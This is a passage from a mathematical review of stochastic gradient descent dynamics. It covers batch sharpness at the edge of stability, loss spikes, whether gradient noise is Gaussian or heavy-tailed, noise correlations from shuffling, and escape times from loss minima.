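$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[g_B^\top H_B\,g_B\big]}{\mathbb E\big[|g_B|^2\big]},$$

which is the average curvature that a step meets on the loss of its own batch, with more weight on batches that have large gradients. To second order, a step changes the loss on its own batch by $-\eta|g_B|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2g_B^\top H_Bg_B$. On average this is negative if batch sharpness is below $2/\eta$ and positive if it is above. For the straight-line example at its best fit, batch sharpness with batches of one is 3.0, while the ordinary sharpness is 2.39.

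The experiments used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and the residual network ResNet-14. The networks were trained on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss, and some runs used 32,000 images or a dataset of house numbers. Batch sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there for every batch size and learning rate tested. The ordinary sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a level below $2/\eta$ that was lower for smaller batches. Above a certain batch size, that level approached $2/\eta$ and training resembled full-batch gradient descent.

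Changing the learning rate or batch size mid-run gave stronger evidence. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness returned to the current value of $2/\eta$. The ordinary sharpness stayed below both the old and new limits, so it can't explain the spike. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch made sharpening resume, but the ordinary sharpness then ended lower than in a run that had used the smaller learning rate from the start. The final sharpness therefore depends on the path of training as well as on the current settings.

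A value of $2/\eta$ doesn't always mean that training has reached a limit. For one parameter with constant curvature $h$, the exact long-run variance of SGD gives

$$\frac{\mathbb E[h\,g_B^2]}{\mathbb E[(\nabla L)^2]} = h + \frac{2-\eta h}{\eta} = \frac2\eta$$

at any stable learning rate, however flat the minimum is. Measurements of this ratio in networks reach $2/\eta$ within a few steps and stay there for most of training. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* uses the ratio as a control. Doubling the learning rate caused a spike only if batch sharpness was already above the new limit, even though the other ratio was at $2/\eta$ in both cases.

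The paper also claims to prove that SGD is unstable on quadratic losses whenever batch sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ by more than a constant times $\eta$, but a small example contradicts this. With two equally likely examples whose losses are $50\,\theta^2$ and $150\,\theta^2$, a learning rate of $\eta = 0.0075$ and a batch size of one, batch sharpness is 280 and $2/\eta$ is 267. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.25 or $-1.25$, so the average of $\theta^2$ falls by 19 percent per step and SGD converges. On average, the loss on the batch just used rises, but the loss on the whole dataset falls. For any choice of the constant, scaling up the curvatures and scaling down the learning rate in proportion gives a counterexample. The case for batch sharpness therefore rests on the experiments.

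All of those experiments train image classifiers with plain SGD. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* leaves open whether language models behave the same way. Ignashin and colleagues trained a small language model, but their learning rates kept $\eta$ times the sharpness at about 0.5 or less, so their results don't settle the question.

### Does injected noise give the same sharpness?

If only the mean and covariance of the noise mattered, full-batch gradient descent with suitable artificial noise should end at the same sharpness as SGD. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* compares SGD at a batch size of 16 with three such variants:

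| Noise added to full-batch training | What it keeps of SGD's noise | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian weights on the examples | differences between examples in both gradient and curvature | settles below $2/\eta$, like SGD |
| Gaussian noise with a diagonal covariance | the variance of each parameter's noise, without correlations | doesn't settle below $2/\eta$ as SGD does |
| Gaussian noise of equal variance in all directions | no directional structure | doesn't settle below $2/\eta$ as SGD does |

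According to the figure's caption, the failure occurs even when the injected noise has the same covariance as SGD's, but neither of the two variants that failed had that covariance. Dropping the correlations between the noise in different parameters can change it greatly. If a single random number drives the noise in $D$ parameters equally, the true noise lies along one direction, and the diagonal version puts only $1/D$ of the variance in that direction. The appendix cited for the comparison contains only a calculation, not another experiment, and it covers the case in which every example has the same Hessian. Batch sharpness then can't exceed the ordinary sharpness, and the stability limit is $2/\eta$, as it is without noise.

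By contrast, noise with the full covariance, recomputed at every step, includes the curvature noise, which grows with the distance from the minimum. On the one-parameter quadratic, Gaussian noise of this kind gives the variance of $\theta$ exactly the same update as SGD. The variance therefore stays finite up to the same curvature in both methods, and that curvature is below $2/\eta$. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* argues that SDE models of SGD typically use only the average Hessian. This is true of models with constant noise, but an SDE whose noise depends on the parameters also includes the curvature differences, though not the overshooting.

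This also removes the apparent conflict with Li, Malladi and Arora, who found that SGD and full-covariance Gaussian noise gave equal test accuracies, since two networks of different sharpness can be equally accurate. Neither study measured the sharpness that training reaches with full-covariance Gaussian noise, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

### Why the plateau is below the limit

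Liao and colleagues extend self-stabilization to SGD. In the two-parameter loss, suppose again that the gradient along $x$ has noise of variance $s^2$. For $y$ to stop rising, $x^2$ must still average $2a$. Noise now supplies part of that spread, so the oscillation no longer has to sustain itself. If $x$ and $y$ vary independently, balancing the variance gives

$$2a\big[1-(1-\eta y)^2\big] = \eta^2s^2,$$

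and for weak noise $y$ settles about $\eta s^2/4a$ below $2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, $a=1$ and $s^2=40$, the approximation gives 19 and the balance itself gives 18.9. The general formula for the gap is

$$\Delta S \approx \frac{\eta\,\beta\,\sigma_u^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Here $\sigma_u^2$ is the noise variance along the steepest direction, $\alpha$ is the rate at which descending the loss would raise the sharpness, and $\beta$ is the squared length of the component of the sharpness gradient perpendicular to that direction.

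Since the noise variance is proportional to $1/B$, halving the batch should double the gap if nothing else changes. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement for three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, however, finds no power law between the batch size and the gap in its experiments, and finds that the final sharpness also depends on the scale of the initial weights and the dataset size. The two results are compatible if runs with different batch sizes reach the edge at points with different $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In that case, the formula explains the gap at a given point but can't predict it from the learning rate and batch size alone.

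The formula keeps the stability limit itself at $2/\eta$. On the one-parameter quadratic, however, curvature noise made SGD's variance diverge earlier than that. Schmid and Murray apply the same condition to the steepest direction of a network. If $\lambda$ is the sharpness and the curvatures of single examples along that direction have variance $\kappa\lambda^2$, the limit is

$$\lambda_0 = \frac{2}{\eta\,(1+\kappa/B)},$$

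a limit that earlier work on the stability of SGD had already identified. Schmid and Murray add a correction for the way gradient noise varies together with the third derivative of the loss, but it changed the result by less than 1 percent in their test. With $\kappa=1$, the limit is $1.88/\eta$ for batches of 16 and $1/\eta$ for batches of one. The standard diffusion does have a limit when the noise grows with distance, but it is $2B/\eta\kappa$, or $32/\eta$ for batches of 16. It comes from the noise alone and vanishes to infinity as the batch grows.

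Their test used a network with 545 parameters, 200 training examples and $\eta=0.1$, so that $2/\eta=20$. They picked 34 points from a full-batch training run, with sharpness ranging from 13.3 to 21.5. At each point they made 60,000 pairs of copies, shifted the two copies slightly in opposite ways along the steepest direction, and gave both one SGD step on the same batch. The gradient noise cancels in the difference between the two copies, so the difference shows whether small displacements grow. The sharpness at which growth began matched the formula at seven batch sizes, with no fitted constants. This confirms where the limit is, but a one-step test from points on a full-batch path doesn't show where long SGD training settles.

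The two effects can act together. Schmid and Murray also argue that batch noise spreads the parameters along many directions, each of which can push the sharpness down, so a theory that follows only the steepest direction is incomplete. $\lambda_0$ is the limit for the average squared distance, but a typical run can remain bounded up to a higher limit, about as far above $2/\eta$ as $\lambda_0$ is below it. Schmid and Murray do not determine where between the two limits training settles.

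### Loss spikes

In the experiments of *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, the loss occasionally jumped at the plateau. This happens when a few batches in a row have unusually high curvature, which makes the steps overshoot. Batch sharpness and the loss spike, then the curvature drops and starts to rise again.

In *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gess and Heydecker (2026) calculated how likely such spikes are in a simple model. The model is a linear network with $n$ hidden units that takes a single number $s$ as input and is trained, one example at a time, to output zero. Its output is $\mu s$, where $\mu$ depends on the weights, so the loss is proportional to $\mu^2$. A step on input $s$ multiplies $\mu$ by about $1-\eta\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ measures the curvature, and lowers $\lambda$ by an amount proportional to $\eta\mu^2/n$. The curvature of a wide network therefore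 hardly changes until $\mu^2$ becomes comparable to $n/\eta$, which is how they define a large spike.

Until then $\log|\mu|$ is a random walk. If input $s_i$ has probability $p_i$, the average change per step is

$$G(\lambda) = \sum_i p_i\,\log\big|1-\eta\lambda s_i^2\big|.$$

A positive $G$ makes a large spike almost certain. If every factor is smaller than 1 in size, no spike can occur. In between, $G$ is negative but some inputs still overshoot, and a spike needs an unlucky sequence of draws. Two of their datasets show that the full-batch loss doesn't reveal which case applies:

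| Inputs (probabilities) | Full-batch factor per step | SGD factors | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.6) and 3 (0.4) | −0.68 | 0.6 and −2.6 | 0.08 |
| 5.92 (0.4) and 3.74 (0.6) | −1.24 | −2.5 and −0.4 | −0.18 |

With the first dataset, full-batch gradient descent converges and SGD spikes. With the second, full-batch gradient descent spikes and SGD usually doesn't.

When $G$ is negative, the probability that $|\mu|$ grows by a factor $M$ is roughly $M^{-\vartheta}$, where $\vartheta$ is the positive solution of $\sum_i p_i|1-\eta\lambda s_i^2|^{\vartheta}=1$. The probabilities of rare events, which are the subject of *large-deviations theory*, often fall exponentially with the size of the system, but here they fall only as a power of it. For a dataset of three inputs and $n=10^{12}$, the estimated probability of a spike is about 0.5 percent at a curvature of $2.60/\eta$, 24 percent at $3.14/\eta$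 and 1.3 percent at $3.95/\eta$, so higher curvature can make spikes rarer. Gess and Heydecker also prove that a substantial drop in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely, so in this model SGD reaches flatter parameters essentially only through spikes.

The exponent $\vartheta$ also connects the two limits of Schmid and Murray. The average of $\mu^2$ grows when $\vartheta$ is below 2, but a typical run grows only when $G$ is positive. When $\vartheta$ is below 2 and $G$ is negative, most runs shrink while a few spikes drive up the average.

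The diffusion does not reproduce SGD's guaranteed spikes. Even when its mean and covariance per step match SGD's, $\log|\mu|$ drifts downward whenever the average curvature is positive, so a spike can only happen by chance. For the first dataset in the table, with $\eta=0.3$ and $\lambda=4/3$, the chance that the loss ever grows a millionfold is about 1 in 13 million under the diffusion, while SGD in a wide enough network is almost certain to produce that growth.

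## Is gradient noise Gaussian and independent from step to step?

The diffusion approximation drives the parameters with Brownian motion, whose increments are Gaussian and independent. Gradient noise comes from sampling examples from a dataset, so it need not have either property. The usual justification is the *central limit theorem*: the sum of many independent random numbers with finite variance is close to Gaussian, whatever their distributions. Researchers apply this theorem to the noise in a single batch gradient, to the noise accumulated over many steps, and to the parameters themselves, often without saying which they mean.

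### What the central limit theorem supports

*Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) gives a typical version of the argument. A batch gradient averages $B$ examples and is therefore nearly Gaussian, so a step of SGD is essentially a step of an Euler–Maruyama simulation of the SDE. The paper calls this argument a heuristic. The proofs of weak approximation don't need the noise in a single step to be Gaussian, only to have finite moments.

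How close a batch gradient is to Gaussian depends on the examples. The *Berry–Esseen theorem* bounds the largest gap between its cumulative distribution and the Gaussian one. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* restates the bound as a constant times $\sqrt{\kappa/B}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $\kappa$ is the *kurtosis* of one example's noise, its average fourth power divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

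Suppose a weight gets a gradient of 1 from one example in a thousand and zero from the rest, perhaps because it serves a rare feature. The kurtosis of its per-example gradient is about 1,000. With batches of 100, about 90 percent of batches contain no such example, so the batch noise is far from Gaussian. After 10,000 steps, however, the run has drawn about 1,000 of these examples, and the sum of their gradients is very close to Gaussian.

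However, along a direction of curvature $h$, the effect of a step on the parameters fades after about $1/(\eta h)$ further steps, so only about that many steps contribute to the sum in the central limit theorem. On a quadratic loss with constant noise, the *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) of the parameter is about $\eta h$ times that of the batch noise when $\eta h$ is small. For the rare feature with $B=100$, the batch noise has an excess kurtosis of about 10. The weight's excess kurtosis is then 0.01 at $\eta h = 0.001$, which is practically Gaussian, and about 6 at $\eta h = 0.5$.

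The parameters are Gaussian only if the curvature and the noise covariance also stay the same across the region where the runs spread out. The Fokker–Planck equation does not require this. In an example from Li and colleagues, the noise grows in proportion to the parameters, and the SDE takes the form that Black and Scholes used for share prices, which gives a distribution far from Gaussian. Non-Gaussian parameters are therefore not evidence against the Fokker–Planck equation.

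### Noise with infinite variance

The central limit theorem fails if the variance is infinite. Suppose that the probability of a value near $x$ falls only as $1/|x|^{\alpha+1}$ for large $x$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. Sums of such numbers converge to an *α-stable distribution* with the same kind of tail. The exponent $\alpha$ is the *tail index*, and a smaller value means more frequent extremes. An α-stable variable $X$ with scale $\sigma$ satisfies

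$$\mathbb E\big[e^{i\omega X}\big] = e^{-|\sigma\omega|^\alpha},$$

which is a Gaussian when $\alpha=2$.

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that every coordinate of the gradient noise has this distribution. They replaced Brownian motion with *Lévy motion* $L^\alpha_t$, a random path whose moves over a time $s$ are α-stable with scale $s^{1/\alpha}$. Unlike Brownian motion, it makes sudden jumps. Their SDE is

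$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\,\sigma\,dL^\alpha_t.$$

Over a time $\eta$ the random part has scale $\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\cdot\eta^{1/\alpha}\sigma = \eta\sigma$, the same as in one step of SGD.

To get the equation for the density, we split the density into waves. In a time $dt$, the noise multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ along one coordinate by $\exp(-\eta^{\alpha-1}\sigma^\alpha|\omega|^\alpha dt)$. Adding the drift gives a *fractional Fokker–Planck equation*:

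$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\!\cdot(p\,\nabla L) - \eta^{\alpha-1}\sigma^\alpha\sum_i\Big(-\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta_i^2}\Big)^{\alpha/2}p.$$

The operator in the sum multiplies each wave by $|\omega_i|^\alpha$. At $\alpha=2$ it is an ordinary second derivative, and the equation is the standard one with noise variance $2\sigma^2$. For smaller $\alpha$, the rate of change at one point depends on the density everywhere, because runs can jump in from far away. This equation is fractional in space, unlike Hennick and De Baerdemacker's, which is fractional in time.

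The diffusion coefficient depends less strongly on the learning rate when the noise is α-stable than when it is Gaussian. Dividing the learning rate by 100 divides the coefficient by 100 with Gaussian noise, but by only 1.6 with $\alpha=1.1$. The linear scaling rule still holds. Averaging $B$ examples multiplies $\sigma^\alpha$ by $B^{1-\alpha}$, so the coefficient depends on the learning rate and batch size only through $(\eta/B)^{\alpha-1}$. The success of the linear scaling rule therefore doesn't show whether the noise is Gaussian or α-stable.

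Gradient noise from a finite dataset with finite gradients always has finite variance, so the α-stable model can at best describe the noise up to the size of the largest gradients in the dataset.

### How Şimşekli and colleagues measured the tail index

The sum of $K_1$ independent α-stable numbers is typically $K_1^{1/\alpha}$ times as large as one of them. Şimşekli and colleagues used an estimator based on this fact. It compares the numbers $X$ with sums $Y$ of $K_1$ of them at a time:

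$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{\text{mean of }\log|Y| \;-\; \text{mean of }\log|X|}{\log K_1}.$$

Independent Gaussian numbers give $\hat\alpha = 2$. In a test on independent α-stable numbers, the estimator was accurate.

They trained fully connected networks and the convolutional network AlexNet on standard image datasets, mostly with batches of 500 and a learning rate of 0.1. At every hundredth step they computed the noise in every batch of the dataset, combined all coordinates of all batches into one list, and applied the estimator to it. On CIFAR-10, $\hat\alpha$ was between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks. For AlexNet it settled between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was wide enough to perform well. Larger batches didn't raise $\hat\alpha$, although noise with finite variance should approach a Gaussian as the batch grows.

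In a nine-layer network, $\hat\alpha$ fell quickly early in training, and accuracy dropped suddenly when $\hat\alpha$ reached its lowest value. Şimşekli and colleagues took this as evidence of a Lévy jump. Overshooting at a large learning rate also causes sudden losses of accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the noise was heavy-tailed.

*On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2019), the longer version of the study, corrected a histogram of noise sizes that had mixed noise from all stages of training. In the corrected version, AlexNet's noise resembles a Gaussian at the first iteration and is heavy-tailed at the last.

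### Objections to the estimate

Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, tested for Gaussian noise directly. At every hundredth step they drew 1,000 independent batches, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions, and ran two standard statistical tests on each projection. They did this for several image classifiers, with these results for the residual network ResNet-18:

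| Batch size | Result of the tests |
|---|---|
| 32 | non-Gaussian throughout training |
| 256 | Gaussian early in training, non-Gaussian later |
| 4,096 | Gaussian throughout training |

If the noise at a batch size of 32 were α-stable, the noise at larger batch sizes would be too, because sums of α-stable numbers keep the same tail index. So the Gaussian result at 4,096 counts against the α-stable model even at small batch sizes. But a random direction mixes all the coordinates, so these tests could miss a few directions in which the noise is far from Gaussian.

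*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* tested individual weights in AlexNet and a residual network and found that the share with Gaussian noise rose with batch size. It concludes that heavy tails indicate that the batch is too small for the central limit theorem to apply. The reported shares are somewhat too high because the test also classified weights with exactly constant noise as Gaussian.

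Panigrahi and colleagues also pointed out that the estimator is valid only if the noise is α-stable and all coordinates are independent with the same distribution. Zeke Xie and colleagues (2021) raised the related objection that pooling the noise from millions of weights mostly shows how much the noise level differs from one weight to another. The SDE depends on how the noise in a given weight varies from batch to batch, and each weight's noise could be Gaussian even if the pooled values have heavy tails.

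Li, Malladi and Arora turned this into a proof. Suppose the noise is exactly Gaussian, and let $V$ be the variance of the sum of $K_1$ coordinates whose individual variances are $v_i$. The estimator then gives on average

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{\log V - \text{mean of }\log v_i}{2\log K_1}.$$

For $K_1 = 10{,}000$, the formula gives the following estimates, although the true value is 2 in every row:

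| Gaussian coordinates | $\hat\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| independent, equal variances | 2 |
| independent, variances that typically differ by a factor of ten | 1.55 |
| equal variances, correlation 0.01 between any two | 1.33 |
| equal variances, correlation 0.1 between any two | 1.14 |
| all identical | 1 |

Small correlations can thus produce estimates like those in the 2019 study, but they must mostly have the same sign, since positive and negative ones cancel in the sum. The proof shows that an estimate near 1.1 is compatible with Gaussian noise, but not that the correlations in real networks mostly have the same sign.

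Li, Malladi and Arora also measured the average squared noise in their image classifiers, and it didn't grow as they drew more batches. It would have grown if the variance were infinite. This fits their finding that replacing SGD's noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance barely changed the test accuracy.

Heavy-tailed α-stable distributions still describe the noise of some image and text models better than Gaussians do, even when a separate tail index is fitted to each parameter, which avoids the objection about pooling. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) reports heavy-tailed noise during fine-tuning of language models. Most theories of SGD's distribution assume finite variance, but *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (2026) derives the probability that the last iterate lands far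 away when the variance is infinite.

### How bounded noise gives heavy-tailed parameters

The parameters can have heavy tails even if the gradient noise at the minimum is bounded. In the straight-line example, let us fix the intercept at its best value of 0.5 and train only the slope. Write $u$ for the distance of the slope from its best value of 1.5. With batches of one, the three data points give gradients of $0$, $u+1$ and $4u-1$, so a step takes $u$ to one of

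$$u, \qquad (1-\eta)\,u - \eta, \qquad (1-4\eta)\,u + \eta,$$

each with probability one third. At the minimum the noise is only ever $0$, $1$ or $-1$.

Each step multiplies $u$ by a random factor $A$ and adds a bounded amount. If the learning rate is below 0.5, no factor exceeds 1 in size, and the runs stay in a bounded interval. At $\eta=0.6$ the factors are 1, 0.4 and −1.4. Drawing the third point $k$ times in a row has probability $3^{-k}$ and multiplies the distance by $1.4^k$. Both quantities are exponential in $k$, so the probability of a large distance falls only as a power of that distance.

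To find the power, suppose that in the long run the probability of $|u|>t$ is $Ct^{-\alpha}$ for large $t$. Far from the minimum we can neglect the added amount, so $|u|$ exceeds $t$ after a step if it exceeded $t/|A|$ before. The probability of that is $C\,\mathbb E\big[(t/|A|)^{-\alpha}\big] = Ct^{-\alpha}\,\mathbb E|A|^\alpha$. It must equal $Ct^{-\alpha}$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E|A|^{\alpha} = 1.$$

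Harry Kesten proved a general version of this result in 1973. The same condition gave the exponent for loss spikes in Gess and Heydecker's model. At $\eta=0.6$ the condition is $\tfrac13(1+0.4^\alpha+1.4^\alpha)=1$, which gives $\alpha\approx1.74$, so the variance of the slope is infinite.

The diffusion also produces heavy tails here, because its noise grows with distance. The average curvature is $\lambda=5/3$, and the variance of the noise grows like $\Gamma u^2$ with $\Gamma=26/9$. Solving the Fokker–Planck equation with zero current gives a tail exponent of $1+2\lambda/(\eta\Gamma)$. The two exponents agree poorly:

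| Learning rate | Tail exponent under SGD | Tail exponent under the diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none, since runs settle within a distance of 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.55 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The diffusion has a power-law tail at every learning rate, but SGD has one only when a step can overshoot. As the learning rate rises past that point, SGD's tail soon becomes much heavier than the diffusion's. At $\eta=0.7$, even SGD's average distance from the minimum is infinite, although gradient descent on all three points would converge up to $\eta=1.2$.

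Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, showed that linear regression with any number of weights has the same structure, with a random matrix in place of the factor $A$. If the matrix never expands distances, the tails are light. If it sometimes expands them but contracts on average, the tails follow a power law whose exponent depends only on the matrix. If the added noise is heavy-tailed enough, the parameters inherit its tail. They extended the result to many other optimizers and to non-convex losses, provided that updates contract on average and sometimes expand distances far from the minimum.

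They also proved that if the inputs can take any value, the tails are heavy at every learning rate. For a single weight with Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and batches of one, the tail exponent is 2 at a learning rate of 0.67 and 4 at 0.38. But at 0.01 it is well above 100, and no experiment could tell such a tail from a Gaussian one.

Mert Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs and any number of weights. They found that the tails of the parameter distribution get heavier with larger learning rates, smaller batches and more parameters, and proposed modeling the parameters with α-stable distributions. Jiao and Keller-Ressel objected in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) that Brownian motion is enough to produce heavy tails. They used a diffusion whose noise is Gaussian at each point but gets stronger as the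 loss rises, the kind of model that Paquette and colleagues justified for problems with many parameters. Across 1,000 runs, Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails, fitted the parameters better than an α-stable distribution did.

Without regularization, their bounds on the tail exponent amount to

$$1+\frac{2B}{\eta h_1}-\frac{h_2+h_3+\cdots}{h_1} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; 1+\frac{2B}{\eta h_1},$$

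where $h_1$ is the largest curvature and $h_2, h_3,\dots$ are the others. The lower bound requires $\eta$ times the sum of the curvatures to be below $2B$. With batches of 64, $\eta h_1=0.5$ and the other curvatures adding up to $10h_1$, the exponent lies between 247 and 257. In linear regression, then, this mechanism produces visibly heavy tails only for small batches or learning rates close to the stability limit.

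### Batches from a shuffled dataset

When training shuffles the dataset once per epoch, the errors in the batch gradients cancel over the epoch if the parameters barely move. A batch whose error is positive in some direction therefore makes negative errors in that direction more likely in the rest of the epoch.

Kühn and Rosenow calculated the size of this effect. In an epoch of $M$ batches, the errors of any two have covariance $-\Sigma/(M-1)$. Two steps that are $k$ apart fall in the same epoch with probability $(M-k)/M$, so for $k$ between 1 and $M$

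$$\operatorname{Cov}(\xi_n,\xi_{n+k}) = -\,\Sigma\,\frac{M-k}{M(M-1)}.$$

With 1,000 batches per epoch, each of these correlations has a magnitude of at most about 0.001. Kühn and Rosenow still detected them in their image classifier by averaging over 5,000 directions and 20,000 steps, and the measured values closely matched the formula. The correlations with all earlier and later steps sum to exactly −1, which cancels the variance of the step itself. The noise therefore has almost no net effect over times much longer than an epoch, whereas the variance of Brownian motion keeps growing.

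This matters in flat directions, where the loss takes longer than an epoch to pull the parameters back. After $k$ steps of an epoch, the accumulated noise has variance $\eta^2\Sigma_{hh}\,k(1-k/M)$ in a direction with noise variance $\Sigma_{hh}$. It starts at zero, peaks halfway through the epoch and returns to zero at the end. The average over the epoch is

$$\frac{\eta^2\,\Sigma_{hh}\,M}{6}.$$

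The diffusion gives $\eta\Sigma_{hh}/2h$ instead, which grows without limit as the curvature $h$ goes to zero. The two are equal at $h=3/(\eta M)$. With momentum $\beta$ the crossover is at $3(1-\beta)/(\eta M)$, or about 0.43 in Kühn and Rosenow's experiment. Below the crossover, the variance of the weights should be proportional to the curvature if the noise is. They measured an exponent of 1.08, close to the predicted 1. Changing the sampling scheme considerably changed the time over which the weights stayed correlated, which supports their conclusion that shuffling is the cause.

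The cancellation is incomplete because the parameters move a little during an epoch. Early errors have more time to decay than late ones, which leaves a random remainder at the end of the epoch. For small $\eta hM$, the variance of this remainder is about $(\eta hM)^2/12$ times what independent batches would give. At $\eta hM=0.1$ this factor is about 1/1,200, so in such directions the standard Fokker–Planck equation overestimates the diffusion coefficient from one epoch to the next by about three orders of magnitude.

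Shuffling can also remove heavy tails. In the slope example, every epoch uses each of the three points once, so it multiplies $u$ by $(1-\eta)(1-4\eta)$ whatever their order. At $\eta=0.6$ this factor is −0.56, so the runs stay bounded, although independent draws gave infinite variance. With larger batches the product depends on which examples share a batch, and with many parameters it also depends on the order of the batches, so heavy tails can return.

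The parameters at the end of an epoch depend only on their values at the start and on the new shuffle. Hodgkinson and Mahoney note that one can therefore treat a whole epoch as a single random step, and the theory of random factors applies again. The master equation then holds from epoch to epoch, but expanding it in small steps works only in directions where an epoch moves the parameters a small fraction of the way to the minimum.

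Gaussian, independent noise is a good description in a middle range of curvatures. With $\eta=0.1$, $M=1{,}000$ and no momentum, shuffling makes the independence assumption inaccurate below a curvature of about 0.03. Above a curvature of about 1, the parameters' fluctuations depend mainly on the last ten or so steps, which may be too few for the central limit theorem to apply unless the batch noise is already close to Gaussian.

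Li, Malladi and Arora found that shuffling made almost no difference to the accuracy of their image classifiers. They took this as a sign that the SDE is just as valid for the sampling methods people use in practice, but accuracy can stay the same while the spread of the weights changes. Kühn and Rosenow's network already classified every training image correctly when they began measuring, so smaller fluctuations in its weights could hardly have shown up in its training accuracy.

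## Can the equation predict which minimum a run ends in?

A network's loss has many minima, and runs that start from the same parameters can end in different ones. The stationary density assigns a probability to each minimum, but an ensemble reaches that density only after its runs have had time to cross between minima, so we need to know how long a crossing takes. Hendrik Kramers calculated this time from the Fokker–Planck equation in 1940, for particles in chemical reactions.

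### Escape from one minimum

Suppose the loss $L$ depends on one parameter and has a minimum at $a$, with curvature $h_a$, and a barrier that peaks at $b$, with curvature $-|h_b|$. The barrier height is $\Delta L = L(b)-L(a)$. Suppose also that the noise is the same everywhere, with temperature $T=\eta s^2/2B$, and that we remove every run that gets past $b$.

If $T$ is much smaller than $\Delta L$, runs leave so rarely that those still in the valley keep the Gibbs shape. The fraction of runs in the valley is then

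$$P = p(a)\sqrt{2\pi T/h_a}.$$

The runs that leave form a steady current $J$, equal at every point of the climb. We can write it as $J=-T\,e^{-L/T}\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\big(e^{L/T}p\big)$. Integrating from $a$ to a point beyond the barrier, where $p=0$, gives

$$J\int e^{L/T}\,d\theta = T\,e^{L(a)/T}\,p(a).$$

Nearly all of the integral comes from the top of the barrier, where it is about $e^{L(b)/T}\sqrt{2\pi T/|h_b|}$. The mean escape time is $P/J$:

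$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_a|h_b|}}\;e^{\Delta L/T}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $B=10$ and $s^2=1$, the temperature is 0.005. If the barrier is 0.05 high and both curvatures have size 1, the escape time $\tau$ is about 138,000, or 1.4 million steps. Halving the learning rate doubles the exponent from 10 to 20, which raises the escape time to about 61 billion steps.

### Noise that depends on curvature and loss

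Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, replaced the constant noise with noise proportional to the curvature, $\Sigma=H/B$. The temperature is then $\eta h_a/2B$ near the minimum and $\eta|h_b|/2B$ near the top of the barrier, and the escape time becomes

$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{|h_b|}\exp\!\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta}\left(\frac{q}{h_a}+\frac{1-q}{|h_b|}\right)\right],$$

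where $q$, between 0 and 1, depends on the path. The curvature of the minimum now appears in the exponent, so SGD leaves sharp minima exponentially faster than flat ones. With constant noise, the curvature affects only the factor in front.

Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, added a second effect for squared-error losses. If the size of each example's error is unrelated to the gradient of the network's output, the noise covariance near a minimum $\theta^*$ is about $2L(\theta)H(\theta^*)/B$, so it grows as a run climbs. The ratio of drift to noise is then proportional to $\nabla L/L=\nabla\log L$, so runs behave as if they were moving on the logarithm of the loss. The escape time is

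$$\tau = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_a|h_b|}}\left[\frac{L(b)}{L(a)}\right]^{\frac{B}{\eta h_a}+1-\frac n2},$$

where $n$ is the number of directions with substantial curvature. This is a power of the ratio of the losses instead of an exponential of their difference.

The three formulas give very different answers for the same barrier. The table shows the number of steps to escape with the settings above, $q=\tfrac12$ and $n=1$.

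| Minimum | Constant noise | Noise proportional to curvature | Noise proportional to curvature and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| curvature 1, loss 0.5 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |
| curvature 4, loss 0.5 | 690,000 | 33,000 | about 360 |
| curvature 1, loss 0.05 | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | $10^{32}$ |

The figure of 360 is rough because the calculation assumes that escapes are rare, and the noise there is too strong for that. It is so much lower than 33,000 mainly because Mori and colleagues use the minimum's curvature to set the noise all the way up the barrier. In the last row, a run must double its loss to escape, and the noise is weak at the bottom. At zero loss the noise vanishes and no run escapes, which the other two formulas fail to predict.

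Noise cannot be proportional to the size of the curvature along the whole path from a minimum to the top of the barrier. The curvature passes through zero between them, at a point where the slope still pushes runs back toward the minimum. With no noise there, the diffusion could never cross that point. The formula of Xie and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses only the curvatures at the minimum and the top of the barrier.

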